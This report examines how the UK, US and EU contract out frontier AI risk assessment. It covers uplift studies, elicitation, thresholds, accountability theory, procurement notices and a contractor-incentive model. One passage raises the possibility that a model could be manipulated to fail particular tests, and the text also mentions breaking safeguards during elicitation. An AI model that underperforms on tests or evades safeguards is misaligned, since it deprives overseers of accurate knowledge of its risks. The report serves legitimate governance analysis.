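# Accountability when states outsource AI risk assessment to private contractors

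## What does a state hand over when it contracts out AI risk assessment?

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI model could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the precautions around the model are good enough. Public bodies that do this work include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a testing centre in the US Commerce Department (first called the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and in late 2026 CAISSI), and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. They concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. All three pay private firms and nonprofits for some of the work.

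The developer is the company that builds the model. The buyer is the public body that commissions and pays for an assessment, and a contractor is a private organisation, commercial or not, that carries out the assessment for the buyer. An assessor is whoever carries out the assessment, whether a contractor or public officials.

A state hands over labour, such as recruiting volunteers, running the model and marking answers. It also hands over more judgement than the word "testing" suggests.

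### One assessment from start to finish

One question in AI risk assessment is whether a new model helps a novice make a biological weapon. This help is called uplift, and it is the difference between what a person can do with the model and what the same person could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Assessors measure uplift by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can or will do.

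The work starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm and by what steps. A contractor that writes the threat model chooses whose uplift the tests will measure. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concludes from its first year of testing that nobody can turn test scores into a statement about risk without a threat model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights of one unreleased model, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For biology, it defined a novice as someone with at least one college-level course in the life sciences but no finished degree. It assumed a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted at least 100 casualties. Other attackers would have been just as defensible.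 According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool skills and turn the same information into working capacity.

A state also hands over the choice of test questions or tasks, which can decide the answer. Two studies from February 2026 used models of the same mid-2025 generation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems on a computer and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a physical laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.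 The two results are compatible because answering questions about laboratory work and doing it are different skills, but a government that had bought only the first study would have a very different picture of how much models help novices than one that had bought only the second.

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Assessors usually use human experts, human novices or an older model, and they decide how much time the humans get, what they may look up and how to keep them motivated. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except colleagues and language models. Novices with language models beat them on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison. It is unclear whether the experts would also have lost with more time. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection instead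 compared its Beam model with another developer's model, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to assess how much Beam adds to existing danger, but it also means that a model can do well by being no more dangerous than its rival.

The assessor also needs access to the model. The AI Security Institute wants a version without trained refusals, and the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further. The developer controls all of these, as well as when testing can begin. A contractor has to decide how hard to press for more access and how prominently to report that it got less than it wanted.

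Once the assessor has access, it tries to draw out the model's full ability, which practitioners call elicitation. It can reword prompts, break safeguards, give the model extra training, or build scaffolding, meaning software that lends the model tools and lets it work in many steps. There is no natural point at which to stop, so the contractor must decide how many hours and how much skill to devote to elicitation, and this is probably the largest single piece of discretion it holds. The AI Security Institute conceded that its own methods had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a motivated attacker might. Participants in the human studies also failed to draw out the models' full ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, and in the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never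 uploaded an image for the model to look at.

Human experts then grade the results, or another AI model does so using a rubric that experts wrote. Gupta and colleagues had at least four graders score each attack plan without knowing which plans had AI help, and brought in another expert when scores diverged too far. Even careful grading involves judgment calls. Hong and colleagues lowered the yield required for success in one task to a fifth of the original figure, after the trial had ended but before they knew which results belonged to which group. They disclosed the change and gave a practical reason for it, but a state would learn of such a change only if its contractor documented it.

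Interpreting the results leaves even more room for judgment. Reflection acknowledged that its Beam trial was small, contained an outlier and was not statistically significant, but still concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". That conclusion does not follow, because a trial too small to detect an effect cannot show that there is none. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws that outside reviewers find. Hong and colleagues also had a null result but interpreted it more carefully. They reported that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they warned against treating the result as a worst case. From pooled data, they estimated that the models might raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold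 (with a range from 0.74 to 2.62).

Last, the assessor compares the finding with a threshold. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the scale, both for plans that novices wrote from scratch with the model and for plans that they improved with it. The biological plans did not meet that test. On a separate criterion, whether the model gave expert-level instruction, biology scored 19% against a threshold of 10%, which the team had set in discussion with its experts. Because the overall rule required a model to exceed every criterion, biology fell below the overall threshold. If exceeding any one criterion had been enough, all four kinds of weapon would have been above it. The team fixed its rules in advance, which is good practice, but choosing them still required judgment.

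After the assessment, the developer or the state decides whether to release the model, delay it, demand more safeguards or warn the public, and in some countries the law limits how far officials may delegate their decisions. But a minister who reads "no material uplift" still relies on every choice described above, usually without knowing that anyone made it.

### Four ways to divide the work

The state can test models with its own staff. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered, and their developers voluntarily submit them for federal review before release (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say that evaluations by public bodies offer better information security, independence from AI companies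 and access to classified material, but are costly and do little to build up a wider field of evaluators.

Contractors can also work inside the public team. This gives the agency scarce expertise and lets it watch the work as it happens, though it takes more coordination. If someone drops a question from the assessment, officials can ask why the same day. But once the report is published, it is harder to tell whether its judgements are the agency's or the contractors'.

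A contractor can also work at arm's length and deliver either a test or a finding. Officials who receive a test, rather than just a document reporting a finding, can run it themselves on this model and later ones and look at the raw answers. But Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result properly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built, so an agency that runs the test itself may still need the contractor to explain the score.

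In the remaining arrangement, the developer hires the auditor and the state relies on the report. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed with the US administration to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. It grew out of a September accord whose terms Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as self-regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside auditors may check the developer's own tests, run different tests of their own, or contribute expertise and staff, and developers choose when to involve them and how deep their work goes. Of these, only an auditor that runs its own tests controls the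 method. The Forum adds that few organisations are qualified for the work and that no technical standards for it exist.

### Who answers to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a court, an audit office or a professional body. Publication alone does not meet this definition, because it does not oblige anyone in particular to scrutinise what is published. A contractor that posts a technical report online is being transparent, but it is not accountable if no one can make it explain the report or penalise it for a bad one.

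For a contracted assessment in a parliamentary system the chain looks like this:

public → parliament → minister → agency → contractor → subcontractor

When one party in the chain delegates authority to another, the second party answers to the first for its actions. Anyone in the middle of the chain is therefore both a forum, which hears explanations from the party below, and an actor, which explains itself to the party above.

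Accountability is weakest between the agency and the contractor. Mulgan (1997), in *Contracting Out and Accountability*, argued that a minister can question and redirect a civil servant about anything at any time, whereas a contractor answers only for the terms of its contract and not for "the many acts of discretion which are not covered by the contract". How much accountability is lost depends on how well the buyer can specify and monitor the service. For rubbish collection the loss may be small. But the steps above suggest that an uplift study consists largely of discretionary decisions that the contract doesn't cover, and a contract can require "adequate elicitation" without anyone agreeing on what that means. Mulgan did allow that having to write down objectives and standards sometimes gives ministers more control than they had over their own departments.

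Governments usually say that they stay accountable whoever does the work. In *Government accountability for outsourced services*, Mulgan (2005) treated this as rhetoric with a real point, which is that ministers are promising not to blame the contractor, even though outsourcing leaves fewer ways to find out what happened. He was writing about Australia, where parliamentary committees could not normally question contractors directly and had to rely on second-hand reports from officials.

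Subcontracting lengthens the chain of accountability. One organisation may write the threat model, another recruit the novices and a third supply the graders. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people have contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for what. When the developer hires the auditor, the auditor owes its contractual duties to the developer, and the state reads the report but has no contract to enforce.

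### Independence and capture

An assessor is independent if its findings are free from pressure. That pressure can come from the developer, which supplies the model and decides how much access to give. It can come from the buyer, which decides whether to renew the contract and may have declared a model safe or dangerous before the assessment. It can also come from the assessor's other business. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an evaluator that depends on steady demand from AI companies has a reason to produce assessments they like.

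An assessor can be independent in one of these respects but not in another. Civil servants who test a model have no clients to please, but they answer to a minister. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and held one seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the team disclosed the arrangement, but a government would still want to know about this tie before relying on the result.

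Capture is slower and harder to identify. It happens when a public task gradually shifts towards the interests of those it is meant to check. An assessor could report every score honestly and still, over several contracts, come to favour tests based on attackers that developers find plausible and thresholds that their models can meet.

### Why a buyer may not notice a bad assessment

A model may score low because it cannot do the task or because the assessor did not try hard enough to make it do so, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the score alone. The AI Security Institute also raised the possibility that someone might in future manipulate a model so that it fails particular tests. A developer has a strong reason to contest a finding that its model is dangerous, and will probably catch a mistake in it, but nobody with access to the model has a similar reason to contest a finding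 that it is safe.

Secrecy removes many of the usual checks. A detailed threat model can be a guide to causing harm. Developers guard information about unreleased models, and assessors keep their questions and methods from developers to keep the tests valid. Even colleagues at the AI Security Institute work on a need-to-know basis, with code names for each company and each testing exercise. As a result, outside experts who might spot a poor rubric or weak elicitation often don't see the work.

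Officials also can't judge a risk assessment by experience, the way they can judge a weather forecast the next day. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts estimated how likely each attack plan was to succeed, and no one could ethically test whether they were right.

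## Which private organisations assess AI risk for governments, and on what terms?

Officials who can't easily tell a good assessment from a bad one depend heavily on picking the right assessor. Procurement law requires them to record that choice, usually in a public notice after the contract is awarded. The notice gives the supplier's name, the contract's value, a description of the work, and often the procedure and the number of bids (called tenders in Britain). The fullest record on AI risk comes from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that houses AISI.

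### Britain's first contracts

When Ian Hogarth became chair of what would be named the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The Taskforce argued that "a neutral third party" had to evaluate AI models so that companies would not be assessing their own. It didn't yet have the staff to do this itself, so its first progress report announced partnerships. One was with ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, would study cyber risks, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would join on secondment to develop evaluations of social effects. The Taskforce also planned to work with the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and a team at RAND. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) reported that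 by the end of October there were 11 partners and the in-house research team had tripled in size.

Few people could do this work, and many of them knew each other. Paul Christiano, who co-founded the organisation behind ARC Evals, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had earlier led a safety evaluation at OpenAI. "Neutral" here meant little more than that the assessor was not the company that built the model, though these ties do not make the findings wrong.

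Unlike the partnership announcements, the award notices give prices. The earliest notice, DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023), is for a direct award, meaning one made without a competition, to the London company Faculty. DSIT signed the £487,325 contract on 5 September 2023, after receiving one tender. The notice's full description of the purchase is "AI Safety Research Services - Link to a unique capability Faculty have."

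DSIT made at least seven more direct awards over the next five months. Trail of Bits won two, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (DSIT, 2023) for £406,100 and *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (DSIT, 2024) for £255,600. FutureHouse in San Francisco won a £235,084 contract for biology evaluations (DSIT, 2024). Gryphon Scientific in Maryland won *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (DSIT, 2024) for £267,618, and Pattern Labs won *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (DSIT, 2024) for £195,434. Rethink Priorities, a US research organisation, won *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (DSIT, 2024) for £155,012. DSIT (2024) also paid Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, £220,000 to help with an uplift study.

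For all of these except the Prolific contract, DSIT justified the lack of competition in the same words as it had for Faculty, changing only the supplier's name. It said that competition was "absent for technical reasons" and that only this supplier could provide the services. That may well have been true in some cases. Hardly anyone had written a dangerous-capability test by late 2023, and the government wanted results for its AI Safety Summit that November. But DSIT described both Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs, less than five months apart, as the only possible supplier of some kind of cyber evaluation. The two jobs may have been quite different, but the descriptions are too short for an outsider to check.

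DSIT's *Variation to "Analysis and Research"* (2024) then extended the Gryphon contract by four weeks and raised its dollar price by half, which brought it to £392,487. DSIT (2024) also raised the Pattern Labs contract by half, to £293,151. Both increases probably stopped at 50% because the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 capped several kinds of unadvertised increase at that level. With these increases, the eight direct awards came to about £2.4 million.

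### Competition and larger contracts

From mid-2024 DSIT invited several suppliers to bid for most of this work. It usually used a dynamic purchasing system, which is a list of approved suppliers that officials can ask to compete without advertising more widely. DSIT filed these awards under the same heading as the uncompeted ones, "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", so the number of tenders is a better guide than the heading to whether suppliers competed.

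The consultancy Deloitte beat three other bidders to a £400,000 DSIT contract for automated tests of what language models can do in chemistry and biology (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). In February 2025 it beat two others to a £950,000 contract, which DSIT had advertised openly (DSIT, *AISI ChemBio*, 2025). Under the second contract, Deloitte was to write questions or tasks, draw up the grading rubrics, and provide expert human baselines and expert graders. DSIT expected it to subcontract the wet-lab studies, which made up 9% of the work. Deloitte was therefore involved in most of the steps at which judgement can change a result. AISI promised "detailed guidance" for each deliverable, and how much Deloitte decided depends on how detailed that guidance was.

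AISI gave contractors more say over its cyber work. In September 2024 DSIT (2024) paid Pattern Labs £459,000 to plan a full set of evaluations for cyber misuse. Pattern Labs had to identify the capabilities most worth measuring, design the tests, and justify both the tests and the claim that the set was comprehensive. It also had to give feedback on other DSIT evaluations. RAND Europe won DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies (HUS)*, a £692,955 contract to both design and run experiments on how much models help attackers of varying skill, although AISI had already chosen which cyber threats to prioritise. Faculty received £298,630 under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) to enrich AISI's threat models of how attackers get round a model's safeguards.

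DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024) required Imperial College Projects to develop a £210,000 laboratory trial "in close iteration with AISI". The trial was to test whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. Under RAND Europe's most recent contract, DSIT (2026) is paying it £348,959 over six months for methods to identify and monitor risks from advanced AI in critical national infrastructure.

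The largest contract for evaluations themselves is DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The initial estimate was £2.5 million, and the total can reach £5 million. Rethink Priorities UK won the contract in July 2025 against 17 other bidders, and 13 of the 18 tenders came from small or medium-sized enterprises. DSIT weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%.

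Seventeen months earlier, DSIT had declared that only Rethink Priorities could supply a set of evaluation tasks. That may have been true at the time, since the field grew quickly in between and the newer contract is broader. But the 18 bids suggest that a lack of competitors is a weak excuse for a direct award in 2025 or later, at least for cyber and autonomy.

It is harder to find out who does the work. The notice lists an address in Eastbourne and a company number, but no delivery team, and it has no entry on subcontracting. The maximum value is 32 times that of the earlier contract, so Rethink Priorities has presumably had to hire evaluators or bring in outside ones. AISI also has its own team for this subject, whose staff test models for cyber and autonomous capabilities before release, according to the job advertisement *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*. The notice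 doesn't make clear whether the contractor's people work within that team or independently of it.

### Contractors that manage other contractors

AISI uses some suppliers to find or pay others. In December 2024 DSIT hired Capgemini as a "Strategic Business Partner" for just over three months, at £1.875 million, as part of an effort to contract "a series of partners to help develop evaluations" (DSIT, 2025). Two months earlier it had given Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations. AISI hoped the fund would "massively increase" the number of evaluations it could run. DSIT published the Smarter Society award almost a year late, more than six months after the contract had ended (DSIT, 2025). It did not say how much of the £2.3 million was Smarter Society's fee and how much was for evaluators, or name any evaluators.

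This adds another party to the chain of accountability. AISI may still use a test written by an evaluator paid from the fund, but a member of parliament who read every DSIT notice would not learn the evaluator's name.

Other large contracts are vaguer still. DSIT's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) is worth £4.9 million, and DSIT describes it only as "Research Unit Strategy Services". Four firms bid, and Amber Labs won. DSIT (2025) also agreed to buy up to £3 million of research and analysis from Frontier Economics over two years, because it wanted a supplier that had built up knowledge of AISI and could work "at pace". Officials write separate statements of work as needs arise, which is convenient but means that outsiders cannot tell in advance what the money will pay for.

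Prolific's second contract is as large as Rethink Priorities' but requires much less judgement. DSIT (2025) received two tenders and agreed to pay up to £5 million for participants and a platform. It planned about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 people for four hours each, or about 16,000 hours in total. It also planned 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with around 1,000 participants. Prolific can influence results mainly through whom it recruits. For example, including a "novice" with a biology degree would make an uplift study's comparison less clear.

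Twenty-three UK contracts signed between September 2023 and December 2025 have a combined maximum value of about £28.7 million. Roughly £10.6 million of that is for writing threat models, building tests or running studies, and the Rethink Priorities contract makes up nearly half of that £10.6 million. Capgemini, Smarter Society, Amber Labs and Frontier Economics account for £12.1 million, some of which presumably reached evaluators.

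### Paying for judgement about the assessments

Two more UK contracts pay for judgements about AI risk in general, or about how to assess it, rather than for tests of a model. In October 2025 DSIT (2025) paid SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on AI risk management, £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods. DSIT awarded the contract directly after receiving one tender, and the explanation was again a lack of competition for technical reasons. An outside review of a public assessor is a good idea, and rare. But AISI's parent ministry chose the reviewer, and it spent less than £65,000, the lowest salary in AISI's advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. That is enough to pay for a careful reading of the methods, but probably not for repeating any of AISI's tests.

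The other is DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a £720,000 direct award to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for producing the second International AI Safety Report. DSIT published its reasons before signing: ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, Mila was his organisation, and the writers had to be "accountable to him as Chair". One can object that ministers created the lack of alternatives when they picked the chair, but DSIT at least gave an argument that readers can dispute, unlike "a unique capability Faculty have".

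### The United States: a ceiling and a much smaller order

In the United States, the contracts come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. In May 2025, the centre planned to buy help with testing models' chemical and biological capabilities "on an as needed basis", according to SAM Daily (2025). NIST's invitation to bid, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, said the purchase still needed approval under the president's cost-cutting order. Without approval, NIST could cancel, and bidders would bear their own costs.

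Approval did come, and in August NIST (2025) announced five winners under the same title:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, in Ohio
- Deloitte Consulting
- Frontier Design Group, in Virginia
- SecureBio, in Massachusetts
- Signature Science, in Texas

Each of them signed a basic ordering agreement, which sets general terms for any later orders. The supplier earns money only when the agency places an order. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* explains that agencies use these agreements when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it or at what price. NIST set a ceiling of $3 million for one year plus four optional years. It called this the "Total Agreement Ceiling Value", which suggests that the five suppliers share it, although Federal Compass lists the full $3 million against SecureBio alone. If they share it and NIST takes up every option,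 the ceiling averages $120,000 per supplier per year.

By late 2025, SecureBio had received one order, for $331,800, or 11% of the $3 million ceiling. Signature Science (2025) mentioned the ceiling when it announced its own selection, but selection alone brought no revenue. The arrangement lets NIST buy quickly from people it has already vetted. NIST can also stop giving work to an assessor whose findings annoy it, without terminating a contract or giving a reason.

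For the cyber work, HigherGov lists a September 2025 order for evaluation tasks from Analygence, a small business in Maryland. The order is worth up to $2.1 million over one year, of which NIST had committed $813,700. Both bids came from firms that already held a place on a NIST contract for cybersecurity support. NIST pays Analygence by the labour hour, regardless of the quality of its tests, so NIST has to judge that quality itself.

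### The European Union: six lots

The AI Office's contractors work closer to enforcement than British and American assessors, who mostly test models that developers have chosen to share. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider to reduce the risks or restrict the model's availability. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the Commission planned to spend €9.08 million on outside help with this, in six lots. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million for loss of control, and €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. That leaves about €1.1 million for the sixth lot, for software to test models that act as agents.

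The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes much the same tasks for each of the five risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and "corresponding thresholds". They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief officials regularly and carry out red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and uplift studies on demand. The thresholds are the most worrying task for accountability, because the same contractor helps decide what counts as too dangerous, builds the test and may then run it.

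A consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners, and GovAI (threat modelling), Nemesys Insights (CBRN expertise) and Equistamp (building evaluations) as subcontractors. Nemesys Insights has also worked with Amazon, an AI developer. Divided evenly over the three-year contract, €1.8 million would give each of the six organisations about €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist.

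The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, which will work until the end of 2028 with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it knows the rules unusually well. But it may be slower than a newcomer to notice a risk that the Code overlooks.

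No public notice seems to name the lead contractors for the other four lots. FAR.AI disclosed that it will do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, but it did not name the lead contractor.

### Suppliers that several governments share

At least three organisations have contracts with more than one of these governments.

| Organisation | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Sources |
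|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | None found | One of five suppliers of chemical and biological evaluations; one order of $331,800 | Partner in the CBRN consortium | Federal Compass; FAR.AI |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods, £63,543 | None found | Partner in the CBRN consortium | DSIT; FAR.AI |
| Deloitte (separate British and American firms) | Chemistry and biology tests, £400,000 and £950,000 | One of five suppliers of chemical and biological evaluations | None found | DSIT; DSIT; NIST |

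All three overlaps involve chemical and biological risk or general methods for assessing risk, where specialists are scarce. Sharing them saves money and makes results easier to compare. In its announcement of the EU contract, SecureBio (2026) said it would fit existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and build new ones. But the governments may also share a blind spot. If the US and the EU both rely on SecureBio's questions to conclude that a model knows little virology, the second conclusion adds much less evidence than it appears to.

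### Contractors compared with in-house staff

AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, up from one the previous summer, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Its red-team job advertisement offered £65,000 to £145,000, so salaries for 30 people would cost very roughly £2 million to £4.4 million a year. Between July 2024 and June 2025, DSIT signed at least 11 contracts for AISI's work, worth up to £15.8 million. This comparison somewhat overstates contractors' importance, because AISI kept hiring and the Frontier Economics contract runs for two years. Even so, AISI was committing several times as much to outside suppliers as it needed to pay a technical team of that size. The £5 million ceiling of the Rethink Priorities contract would cover 34 to 77 years of a researcher's salary, before overheads.

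AISI is also putting more than £15 million into grants to support outside research on solutions rather than to buy assessments. In the United States, NIST places only small orders with contractors, but it can do more testing than those orders cover because it can call on evaluators from across government.

### What the notices leave out

Some of the gaps are due to carelessness. DSIT published one contract under the title "5000000", another as "235084" and the SaferAI review as "Justification", so anyone who searches the database for AI safety contracts by title will miss several of them. In September 2023 it recorded Trail of Bits as a London company larger than a small or medium-sized business, and four months later as a small or medium-sized company in New York.

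Other gaps in the notices matter more. The older notice form, which DSIT used for most of these awards, has no field for conflicts of interest, so a reader can't find out from it whether a supplier also works for the developers it assesses. The newer form, which DSIT used for Mila, has one. DSIT entered "Yes" to show that it had prepared a conflicts assessment, but the notice doesn't include the assessment. The notices also don't show whether a contractor gets access to unreleased models, whether it may publish its findings, or whether AISI can use the contractor's tests after the contractor leaves. The contracts may cover some of this, and DSIT has released some of them in redacted form.

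The notices also do not record how good the work was. The closest indication is whether DSIT hired a supplier again. Faculty, Trail of Bits, Pattern Labs, Deloitte, Prolific, RAND Europe and Rethink Priorities have each won at least two contracts from DSIT. They may have won further work because they did the first job well, because they were easy to work with, or because few other suppliers had done anything similar.

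## Why do governments buy this work, and what does theory say about its quality?

When DSIT explained a direct award, it usually said that only one supplier could do the job. That explains why it chose the supplier, but not why the government bought the work instead of doing it itself. The case for buying is stronger than DSIT's notices suggest.

### The case for buying

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring specialists directly. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported in 2023 that its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Contractors aren't bound by public pay scales, and they can spread the cost of an expensive specialist over several clients. They still have to pay market salaries, so outsourcing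 doesn't make specialists cheap.

An agency may also need some skills for only a few weeks. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports how much labour 11 people who work on AI auditing thought each kind of test would take. They expected that within one to three years, if the risks prove serious, having weapons experts probe a single model would take 10 to 100 full-time staff working for a month. A standard benchmark (a fixed set of questions) would take one to three people working for a week. Few agencies could justify keeping 100 weapons specialists on the payroll between models.

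Contractors can often start sooner. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when a risk could cause harm soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. Public agencies tend to spend cautiously and build new teams slowly, while start-ups take on projects that may fail. Urgency doesn't always favour contractors, though. Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, thought that governments should rarely produce what they need in-house, but he gave the Manhattan Project as an exception, "when time was of the essence".

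Some suppliers already own a suitable test. If the test works on any model, the government can get results within days and doesn't have to pay for the years of work behind it.

The last argument for outsourcing is that contractors are more distant from ministers. A government that has sought AI investment has a reason to prefer favourable findings, and the public may be more willing to believe an outside firm than an official whose minister wants a particular answer. However, this distance also has a disadvantage for the firm.

 

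Williamson argued that a government can blame an outside supplier more easily than its own agency when things go wrong, and that the supplier will therefore avoid actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. For an AI assessor, a stark warning about a popular model would be one such action.

### When the contract can't specify quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled the choice between an employee and a contractor. If a contract could cover everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could demand the same work from either. Their model is about what happens in the gaps. Whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality:

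- *e* is the effort spent on finding ways to cut costs, *c(e)* is the money saved, and *b(e)* is the quality lost as a result.
- *i* is the effort spent on finding improvements, and *β(i)* is what they are worth after paying for them.

With effort measured in money, the net gain to society is *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A contractor controls how it does the work, so it can cut costs without the buyer's approval. It keeps the whole saving, *c(e)*, and bears none of the lost quality, *b(e)*. To get paid for an improvement worth *β(i)*, it must negotiate with the buyer, and in the model they are assumed to split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*, which does not include *b(e)*.

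An employee needs permission to cut costs or improve quality, and has to bargain over the net value of either change. The employee maximises *(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*, where *λ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the employee is to replace. The employee takes lost quality into account, but gets so little of the benefit that they put too little effort into both savings and improvements.

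In theory, a contractor always has lower costs than a government employee. The contractor cuts costs too much but puts at least as much effort into improvements as the employee does, so quality may be higher or lower.

Suppose a contractor can save £200,000 by putting less effort into drawing out a model's abilities. It skips some of the extra training and gives the scaffolding to a junior engineer. Planning this takes £20,000 of management time. The lost quality, *b*, is the expected cost to the public of relying on a weaker test. Suppose also that *λ* is 0.8 for a civil servant in the same position, who would then get 40% of any net gain.

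| Lost quality (*b*) | Net gain to society | Contractor's gain | Civil servant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 | £130,000 | £180,000 | £40,000 |
| £160,000 | £20,000 | £180,000 | −£4,000 |
| £190,000 | −£10,000 | £180,000 | −£16,000 |
| £1,000,000 | −£820,000 | £180,000 | −£20,000 (permission refused) |

The contractor makes the cut in every row, because its gain never changes. The civil servant makes it only when *b* is £50,000, and so passes up a worthwhile saving when *b* is £160,000. That is the price of weak incentives. (Real civil servants don't receive 40% of what they save, so their incentives are probably weaker still.)

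Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, which rules out the bottom row of the example. A missed danger could easily break that assumption, which strengthens the case for doing the work in-house.

They also assumed that the buyer can see the cut but can't prove it to a court. A buyer who sees it can at least treat the finding with suspicion, but here the buyer can't see it. Hidden effort is a problem inside government too, because a civil servant can give up on a difficult AI model without asking anyone's permission. The civil servant still doesn't gain £200,000 by stopping early. That matters, but it gives in-house work a smaller advantage than their model predicts.

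### When buying still wins

In the model, buying is clearly better when cutting costs does little damage to quality, as in the standard example of rubbish collection. It is also better when there is little to cut and employees have weak reasons to innovate. Hart and colleagues favoured private weapons makers because innovation matters greatly in weapons design and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform.

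Some AI assessment fits this description. A buyer can check whether a recruitment firm supplied 200 people without biology degrees, and can rerun a fixed set of questions to see whether it gets the same score. Elicitation and writing threat models don't fit, because the buyer has no specification to check them against. But a clever new method is worth most in these tasks, which is a reason to use contractors, who have a stronger incentive to innovate.

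The model is inconclusive when skimping and innovation both matter a lot. Hart and colleagues put schools and hospitals in this group. They expected competition to help with schools, since parents can move their children, but to help less with hospitals, since patients often can't tell when a hospital has skimped on their care. AI assessment looks more like hospitals, because having eighteen bidders is of limited use if the buyer can't tell which would try hardest.

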